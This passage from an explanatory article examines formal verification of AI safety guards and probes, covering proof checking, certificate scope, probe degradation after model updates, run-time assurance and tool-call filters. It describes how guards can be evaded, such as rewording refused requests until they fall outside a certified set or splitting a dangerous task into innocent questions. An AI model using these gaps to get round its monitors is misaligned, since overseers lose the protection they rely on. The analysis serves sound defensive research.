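The 2026 contest included 60 problems of this type. Five tools each proved 14 of them. α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples, vibecheck 39, PyRAT 7, and CORA none. The winner's only penalty in the main track came from this set, which its own team had proposed. Such tests can reveal bugs in a verifier, but passing them does not prove that it has none.

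Rounding also affects how counterexamples are checked. In earlier years the organisers accepted a counterexample if it came within a small tolerance of violating the property, which changed the property being tested. Suppose a guard flags scores above zero and its lowest score in a box is 0.00005. The guard flags the whole box, so UNSAT is correct. With a tolerance of 0.0001, however, the input with the lowest score would have counted as a counterexample, so SAT would have been correct as well.

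Since 2026, a counterexample's input has to lie exactly inside the specified set, and the organisers run the network on it with one fixed version of the software. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample counts as correct and can be used against tools that answered UNSAT. If the output falls short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but the result doesn't count against other tools. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases still depend on the machine.

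### Proofs that a small program can check

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. An UNSAT result, which means that no counterexample exists, normally comes without evidence, so a user has to trust the verifier, a large program optimised for speed. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes an alternative in which the verifier writes out a proof and a much simpler program checks it, so the user has to trust only the checker.

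*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) uses a tree as the proof. Each branching point splits a ReLU into on and off, and each end of a branch carries instructions for combining the constraints into a contradiction. The network from the section on algorithms, ReLU(x + 0.5) − ReLU(x), needs only one split. Write y₁ and y₂ for the outputs of its two units. A counterexample would need a negative output, so y₂ > y₁. If the second unit is on, three constraints hold:

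- y₁ ≥ x + 0.5
- x = y₂
- y₂ > y₁

Adding the left sides and the right sides gives y₁ + x + y₂ > x + 0.5 + y₂ + y₁, which simplifies to 0 > 0.5. If the second unit is off, the first two constraints become y₁ ≥ 0 and 0 = y₂, and the sum simplifies to 0 > 0. Both are impossible, so no counterexample exists.

In larger proofs each constraint also has a multiplier. The verifier has already done the hard part, finding the splits and multipliers. The checker only goes through the tree and computes sums of products, without any division, which makes it less prone to numerical error. If rounding has caused the verifier to report a false UNSAT, the check fails at the end of a branch and the user gets a warning.

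The main drawback of these proofs is their size. A counterexample is always short, but short proofs for every UNSAT verdict would imply that NP equals coNP, which most computer scientists doubt. According to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), writing proofs slows a verifier down because the proofs take up a lot of memory and the verifier has to switch off optimisations that the proof format does not support. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) presents methods for removing unnecessary steps from proofs. The best method shrank proofs by 37 to 82 percent on average and cut checking time by 30 to 88 percent.

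The checker can have bugs too. Marabou's first checker was written in C++, and its own floating-point arithmetic raised doubts. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024) rebuilt it in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, and proved the mathematics behind the check. Proof checking is spreading to other verifiers. Ladner and colleagues cite *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, by Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, as part of this recent work, and call mandatory proofs for UNSAT results a longer-term goal for the contest.

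Linear probes and heads don't need this machinery, because every floating-point weight equals a fraction and an auditor can recompute the lowest score in a box with exact fractions in a few lines of code. But even a checked proof applies to the function computed without rounding, so the margin for rounding is still necessary.

### Thresholds, tokenisers and length limits

The software around a guard determines which numbers reach it and what happens to its score. Whether a certificate holds in deployment depends on these details, even if the verifier doesn't check them.

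A change of threshold is the simplest case. In the earlier example with the smaller box, the lowest score was 0.62 and the threshold was 0.5. If the operator later raises the threshold to 0.65 to reduce false alarms, the certificate no longer applies, even though the weights are the same. A certificate that gives the lowest score, rather than only "UNSAT", covers every threshold below 0.62.

Certificates about sets of texts or word vectors depend on the tokeniser, which splits text into tokens. If an update splits a word differently, the guard receives different vectors for the same sentence, and these may lie outside the certified set. Length limits matter too, because if an application keeps only the first 512 tokens of a prompt, the guard never receives a harmful request that starts at token 600. Many probes, including Khatri's, also rescale their inputs using averages from the training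 data, so the verified function includes those averages as well as the weights.

### Probes after an update to the main model

Retraining a guard produces a new function that needs a new proof. For a probe, updating the model it reads is the harder case. The probe's weights stay the same, so everything proved about its score on given activations remains true, but harmful prompts may now produce different activations.

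Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then updated the models without changing the probes. The probes were trained to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations and personal data, and to distinguish unsafe prompts from safe ones that resemble them. The updates were mainly quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits, and fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small additional matrices, or QLoRA, which does the same on a quantised model. The table covers 2,520 combinations of probe and update.

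| Update | Median change in AUC | Lost at least 0.05 | Fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, three kinds | −0.002 to −0.006 | 0.8% to 3.3% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, merged into the weights | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

Losses differed greatly between types of probe. Of the probes for personal data, 57 percent lost at least 0.05, compared with 36 percent of those for harmful requests and 8 percent of those that separate unsafe prompts from similar safe ones. At a threshold that allows 1 percent false alarms, the median detection rate of probes for harmful requests fell by 10 percentage points after an update.

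Fine-tuning had mostly moved the relevant direction rather than erased it, since new probes trained on the updated activations recovered a median of 98 percent of the lost performance. Duan also found a repair that needs no labelled examples. A developer runs the same prompts through the old and new models, fits a map from the new activations to the old ones, and gives the mapped activations to the old probe. In a test of 216 combinations, this repaired all 111 that needed it. Recovering half the lost AUC counted as a repair, which is a lenient criterion, but the probes for personal data returned almost exactly to their original level.

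The repaired probe needs a new certificate. If A is linear, the probe's score is w·(Ax) + b. This is a linear probe with weights Aᵀw, so the certified radius becomes the margin divided by the length of Aᵀw. If A doubles distances in the direction the probe measures, the radius is half as large for the same margin.

### What a certificate should state

A usable certificate has to identify the deployed system closely enough for an operator to notice when it no longer applies.

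| Part | What to state | What calls for a new certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Property | the input set and the lowest score proved on it | a threshold above that score |
| Weights | a digital fingerprint of the weights in service, after any quantisation | retraining, compression or repair |
| Arithmetic | number formats, and the rounding error the proof allows for | a format or machine that can exceed this error |
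| Preprocessing | tokeniser, length limit, splitting of long texts, rescaling constants | a change to any of these |
| Main model, for probes | version, layer and any fine-tuning | any update, above all fine-tuning |
| Evidence | verifier and version, with a checkable proof if there is one | a bug in the verifier that affects the result |

Software can enforce much of this. When an application starts, it can compare the fingerprints of the guard, the tokeniser and the main model with those in the certificate, and raise an alarm if any differ. For a linear guard, repeating the proof with every release is quick. Rebuilding the input set takes longer, because somebody has to run the harmful prompts through the new version of the model and check that their activations still fall inside the set.

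## What a certified guard says about the system it guards

Suppose a developer has a valid certificate that a guard flags every input in a set S, and the certificate applies to the version in service. The developer would like to conclude that the whole system is safe. That conclusion needs three more premises:

- Every harmful input falls in S.
- An alarm stops the harm.
- Nothing harmful bypasses the guard.

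A network verifier checks none of these. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, give a general formula for such arguments, which they apply to networks that control cars and medical devices. For a guard g with a property ψ, it amounts to two statements:

1. g has the property ψ.
2. For every function f with the property ψ, the system that uses f as its guard is safe.

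A verifier can prove the first statement. The second has to hold for every f, including a guard that flags exactly the inputs in S. If any harmful input lies outside S, this guard lets it through, so the second statement is false.

### When S covers part of the harmful traffic

Kezins and colleagues drew a box around harmful prompts for their Llama classifier, and it contained 23 percent of new harmful prompts. If the classifier had been proven to flag everything in the box, the certificate would guarantee an alarm for about 2,300 of 10,000 harmful requests from the same source. The classifier might well catch the other 7,700 too, but the certificate would still be true if the classifier missed all of them.

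The share of harmful requests that succeed is at most the sum of four shares:

bypasses + requests outside S + misses inside S + alarms that fail to stop the harm

If 1 percent of requests bypass the guard and 0.1 percent set off an alarm that fails, the limit is 1 + 77 + 0 + 0.1 = 78.1 percent. The 77 is the percentage of harmful requests outside S, and the 0 reflects the certificate's guarantee that the classifier misses none inside S. If the classifier instead missed 1 percent of the requests inside S, the limit would rise by only 0.23 points. For the certificate alone to guarantee a miss rate of 0.1 percent, S would have to contain 99.9 percent of harmful requests.

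Attackers make coverage worse over time. An attacker whose request falls in S gets a refusal, rewords it and tries again, so successful requests increasingly come from outside S.

A user can also split a dangerous project into ten questions that each look innocent, then combine the answers. A guard that reads one exchange at a time could classify all ten questions correctly and still not prevent the harm.

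### Run-time assurance

Engineers use small verified components to protect large unverified ones. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how a student pilot in an F-16 passed out in May 2016 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system called Auto GCAS then levelled the wings and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

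Auto GCAS is an example of run-time assurance. A primary controller, which may be a person or a neural network, flies the aircraft. A monitor tracks the aircraft's state and the controller's commands, and a backup takes over when the monitor predicts danger. If engineers have verified this mechanism, the guarantee holds whatever the primary controller does. The proof doesn't get harder as the primary controller grows, and it doesn't have to be redone when the controller changes. The third premise of the argument for verifying guards requires this independence from the primary controller.

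The proof depends on carefully choosing the states in which the monitor lets the primary controller carry on. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall, moving at 100 miles per hour, which has not crashed yet but can no longer stop in time. The monitor must therefore allow only states from which the car can still stop. If the brakes slow the car by 8 metres per second every second, a car at speed v needs v²/16 metres to stop, or 25 metres at 20 metres per second. The monitor brakes whenever the next command would leave the car less than its stopping distance from the wall. To prove that the car never hits the wall, an engineer has to analyse the brakes and the monitor, but not the driver.

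This design is called the Simplex architecture when the mechanism switches between the two controllers. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends it when a learned system still can't be completely verified. The backup can even be unverified. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replaced the advance proof about the backup controller with checks during operation. In one of their case studies, neural networks provably avoid collisions within groups of F-16s despite sometimes issuing unsafe commands.

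### Neural safety certificates

For the car, v²/16 describes the safe states exactly. For more complicated machines nobody has such a formula, so researchers train a small network V to represent it, with V(x) ≤ 0 meaning that state x is safe. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, require two properties:

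- **Constraint satisfaction:** if V(x) ≤ 0, the state x itself breaks no safety rule.
- **Forward invariance:** if V(x) ≤ 0, the next state also has V ≤ 0.

Together they imply that a machine that starts in a safe state never breaks a rule, however long it runs. The proof has to cover every state within fixed limits, not just the neighbourhoods of known examples.

Yang and colleagues turned nine control tasks into a benchmark called cersyve. The states have two to six dimensions. Each problem file combines the safety network, the controller and the machine's equations of motion, so an ordinary verifier can process it. In the 2026 contest that Ladner and colleagues report, three tools settled all 12 cersyve problems, with six proofs and six counterexamples. The benchmark includes networks before and after fine-tuning, so we would expect an even split if the fine-tuning repaired networks that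 had failed.

These proofs are already hard to get for systems with only a few dimensions. Yang and colleagues report that verifying a fairly small network for a four-dimensional system can take more than two hours on an ordinary computer. The older approach covers the states with a grid. At 100 points per dimension, it needs 10⁴ points for two dimensions and 10¹² for six, and it would need 10²⁰⁴⁸ for the 1,024 numbers that HaloGuard 2.0 passes to its head.

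Training can also satisfy the two properties in a useless way. When a verifier finds counterexamples and the developer trains on them, the region with V ≤ 0 tends to shrink, because fewer states then have to meet the conditions. In some of Yang and colleagues' experiments, the region disappeared. This may be partly because each counterexample corrects the network only locally. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) tries to fix this by searching for counterexamples across the whole space.

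Other tools track a controller and the machine it controls together, usually for a limited time. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 such problems. In one, a network with five layers of 20 neurons controls a car's speed, and the question is whether the car keeps its distance for five seconds after the car ahead slows down. The specification fixes both cars' starting speeds to within 0.2 metres per second. Researchers choose narrow questions like this even when the physics is known and the network is tiny.

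### Which of these conditions hold for language

| Condition | Aircraft or car | Chatbot with a guard |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the state | a few measured numbers | the conversation, and what the user knows and intends |
| Prediction of the next state | equations of motion | none for what a person does with an answer |
| Unsafe states | a formula, such as "less than 30 metres apart" | no formula for harm |
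| Fallback | a manoeuvre that must start early enough | a refusal, available before any answer goes out |
| Control over every output | part of the design | depends on the surrounding software |

The fallback is easier for a chatbot than for an aircraft. An F-16 cannot stop in mid-air, so Auto GCAS has to predict a collision several seconds ahead. A chatbot can refuse at any moment, which is usually safe but may do harm if somebody needs urgent medical advice. Stopping safely is harder once the user has seen part of the answer or an agent has deleted half of a set of files.

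Recognising danger is the harder part when the input is language. Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from flying into the ground, calculates danger from altitude, speed and terrain. A guard relies on a learned classifier, so the component meant to provide the guarantee has the same weakness as the model it protects. Proving that the classifier flags every input in the set S doesn't remove this weakness unless S contains the harmful inputs.

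Some developers of gates for language models acknowledge the difference. In *ADMITBench* (2026), a language model proposes an industrial action and an independent program decides whether it is admissible. *ADMITBench* borrows this separation from run-time assurance but states that it does not inherit the formal guarantees. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes a gate for changes to cloud infrastructure. The gate strictly enforces its approval procedure but gives only probabilistic confidence that an approved change is the right one.

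### A filter for tool calls

The conditions are closer to being met when a language model acts through a fixed set of tools. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) describes a filter for this case that contains no learned classifier. An engineer defines a few yes-or-no facts, such as "inside a protected directory", and the filter lists the types of action permitted for each combination. One action, HALT, is always permitted and hands control to a person.

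The method estimates from logs how likely each action is to lead to each new combination of facts. It then works out the worst risk that any agent behind the filter could create:

risk with k steps left = the highest value, over all permitted actions, of the average risk with k − 1 steps left

The calculation sets the risk to 1 once an irreversible harm has occurred and to 0 after HALT. Because logs are only a sample, it also assumes the worst probabilities consistent with the data.

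That caution can require a lot of data. Suppose an action has two possible outcomes, harmless and harmful, the filter covers 20 combinations of facts and actions, and the developer wants 95 percent confidence. After 1,000 logged uses without any harm, the formula's upper limit on the risk is still 5.8 percent per use. Lowering it to 0.58 percent takes 100,000 harmless uses. If the engineer knows that an action cannot cause the harm, its risk is zero and no data is needed.

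The certificate for Baheri and Wei's filter covers every model that complies with the filter, so a company can replace its model without a new calculation. In tests with the filter, seven controllers, six of them built on open-weight models, produced no unsafe outcomes in 1,050 episodes. In a file-system sandbox, the filter remained sound, while a simpler method that relied on the logged frequencies certified a system as safe despite a hazard that was missing from the logs.

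The guarantee holds only if the engineer lists every possible outcome of an action and the facts capture everything in the history that affects what happens next. Baheri and Wei also calculate how much risk small violations can add. If the omitted history can shift the outcome probabilities by a total of 0.01, the risk in a 20-step task may rise by up to 10 percentage points.

The filter can keep an agent out of a protected directory because software can check which directory a command refers to. It cannot distinguish a fraudulent email from an honest one if both count as "send email". A developer would need a classifier for that, and would again face the question of what S contains.

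### Assume-guarantee verification

Proofs about systems with several parts often use assume-guarantee reasoning. If part 1 has property P whenever assumption A holds, and part 2 always makes A true, then the two together have P. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) proposed this for systems with neural networks, and identified choosing the assumptions as the main difficulty. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) puts the camera and vision network in one part, and the controller and the physics in the other, so that standard tools can analyse the second part.

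Daggitt and colleagues have an example in which everything fits together. A car drives along a straight road in a crosswind. At each step, a network receives the current and previous sensor readings of the car's sideways position, s and s′, and changes the car's sideways velocity. The wind changes by at most 1 per step and each reading is off by at most 0.25. The network has to satisfy one property:

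if both readings lie between −3.25 and 3.25, the output is less than 1.25 away from s′ − 2s

The network has only two inputs, so this is easy to verify. The equations of motion give the next position as

2 · (current position) − (previous position) + output + change in wind

If the output were exactly s′ − 2s and the readings were exact, the two positions would cancel and only the change in wind would remain. The errors add at most 2 × 0.25 for the current reading, 0.25 for the previous one and 1.25 for the network. With at most 1 for the change in wind, the next position is less than 0.5 + 0.25 + 1.25 + 1 = 3 from the middle of the road. The next reading is therefore below 3.25, so the property applies again at the following step, and a car that starts in the middle always stays less than 3 units from it.

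The figures 3.25 and 1.25 in this specification are calculated from properties of the road, the wind and the sensor, but a guard's developer has no comparable way to calculate which vectors S has to contain.

To verify a guard by assume-guarantee reasoning, developers would have to prove that the backbone maps every harmful text to a vector in S, that the head raises an alarm for every vector in S, and that the software blocks the answer whenever there is an alarm. They can already prove the head's part for linear heads. The software's part is ordinary program verification, and proving it would have ruled out the software error in Anthropic's first public test. They cannot prove the backbone's part, partly because the backbone is too large and partly because "every harmful text" has no formal definition.

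*Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025), by Hai Duong and colleagues, eases the problem of size. It presents CoVeNN, a program that cuts a large network into several consecutive pieces and uses the limits it proves on each piece's outputs as the input set for the next. In the paper's illustration, the first piece's output provably lies between −5 and 5, but that range is too wide to prove the required property of the second piece. Sampled values lie between −2 and 2, and CoVeNN tries to prove a range of −3 to 3. The attempt fails, but CoVeNN uses the resulting bounds to establish a range of −4 to 4, which is tight enough.

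In tests with 24 gigabytes of GPU memory, CoVeNN proved 95 of 140 robustness properties of seven image networks. Used on their own, NeuralSAT proved 14 and α,β-CROWN proved 11, largely because both ran out of memory on the deeper networks. CoVeNN proved 13 of the 20 properties of the deepest network, which has 110 layers. That network has no attention layers and only 706,000 parameters, about 400 times fewer than GLiGuard. Even a version of CoVeNN that could handle GLiGuard would need a set of texts to start from.

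### Three thousand tests without a miss

A developer can also draw harmful prompts at random from some source and count how many the guard misses. If the guard misses a share p of such prompts, the chance that it catches all n independently drawn prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.001 and n = 3,000, that chance is just under 5 percent. A developer who finds no misses in 3,000 tests can therefore conclude, with 95 percent confidence, that the miss rate is below about 0.1 percent.

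This is much better than the 77 percent left open in the example above, and it doesn't require a set S. The test also runs the whole guard, including the backbone, the tokeniser and the rounding, which a proof about the head leaves out. For harmful prompts that resemble the test prompts, testing gives stronger evidence than the proof.

However, the 0.1 percent figure applies only to prompts from the same source as the test prompts, and an attacker looks for prompts the guard misses. A guard with a true miss rate of 0.05 percent would still have a 22 percent chance of passing the test. Someone who tried 10,000 independent prompts from that source against it would have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one that gets through, and could then reuse or publish it. By contrast, no attack inside S can succeed, however many the attacker tries. A proof is most useful when S contains everything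 the attacker can do, for example when the attacker can add only a limited number of tokens to the end of a prompt.

Testing also becomes impractical when failures must be extremely rare. Hobbs and colleagues cite commercial aviation's requirement that the most serious failures occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years for one aircraft. Engineers have to rely on analysis for such claims, and they can because they know the physics well enough. Testing is more practical for a guard whose developer only needs to show a miss rate of 0.1 percent on ordinary traffic.

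### What certification can still contribute

Certificates are useful for failures that a developer can describe without defining harm. For instance, a proof can show that numerical variation between machines never changes a probe's classification of a given activation, or that adding trailing spaces never makes a guard pass an input it would otherwise flag. A test of 3,000 prompts could miss such a failure if it occurs only once in a million.

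A failed proof can also help, because a complete verifier returns a counterexample. In the 2026 contest, four tools refuted all 50 monotonicity properties of ACAS Xu networks. For guards, a counterexample is less useful when it is a vector that matches no known text, as with the safeNLP filters. A developer can still train the guard on such vectors, as Yang and colleagues do with states, provided it stays accurate on real text.

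Verification can also check a new version of a guard against the old one. The contest had 50 problems that, judging by their name, compare ACAS Xu networks of the same structure. α,β-CROWN proved 46 and refuted four. A developer who compresses a guard's head could run such a comparison before every release.

Auditors may also want certificates. *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* (Fink, Adiego and colleagues, 2025) reports that three recent standards documents, including ISO/IEC 24029 on the robustness of neural networks, recommend formal methods for high-risk systems. The documents also describe how to write a specification. A safety engineer states the requirement, a control engineer turns it into concrete limits, and a specialist in formal methods encodes those limits for a verifier. This process works for "The temperature must never go above 60°C", but not for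 "The model must not help anyone build a weapon", because the control engineer can't turn that requirement into concrete limits.

In aviation, the European regulator EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance (ForMuLA)* in April 2023. Collins also gave the verification contest a set of networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft part will last. In 2026, seven tools settled all 62 problems in this set, with 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples. The properties require, for example, that the estimate stay within a given range when the sensor readings stay within theirs. An engineer can judge whether such a property matters, but this is much harder when the property is about a box of embeddings.

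The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but it does not require mathematical proof. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others. A guard on a general chatbot would not normally fall under these requirements by itself, but it could as part of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants. A certificate could then support the robustness claim, but the provider would still need evidence that the certified set matches the system's real inputs.

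### The dispute over guaranteed safety

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) addresses the wider problem of getting from a proof to a safe system. It proposes that advanced AI systems should come with quantitative safety guarantees, because testing alone, it argues, cannot justify enough confidence in systems whose failures could be catastrophic. The approach combines a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a bound on a probability.

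In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols with fully stated rules, and that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules. Even with such rules, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough to derive strong guarantees about the real world. Dickson therefore expects no strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term.

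Supporters can answer that engineers have always proved things about models. Auto GCAS relies on an imperfect model of an aircraft and still saves pilots. Hobbs and colleagues accept that a guarantee no longer holds when reality differs significantly from the model, and recommend models that include the uncertainty explicitly. Baheri and Wei do this for software agents by allowing for every set of probabilities consistent with their logs. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) goes further and argues that safe deployment of language-model agents needs linked probabilistic contracts between layers. The open problems it lists include guarantees for environments whose behaviour changes over time.

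These replies are convincing for aircraft and file systems, where people either know the rules or wrote them, but they do little to answer Dickson's objection for the harms that chatbot guards are meant to prevent. If a chatbot explains how to make a pathogen, the damage depends on what the reader already knows, has access to and decides to do, and nobody has a model of these factors that could be used to bound the damage.

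A certified guard also provides less than Dalrymple and colleagues ask for. It comes with a proof and a specification about vectors, but no world model that connects those vectors to harm. Coding agents like the one behind vibecheck are making verifiers easier to build, but easier verification would not supply that model or make S easier to choose.
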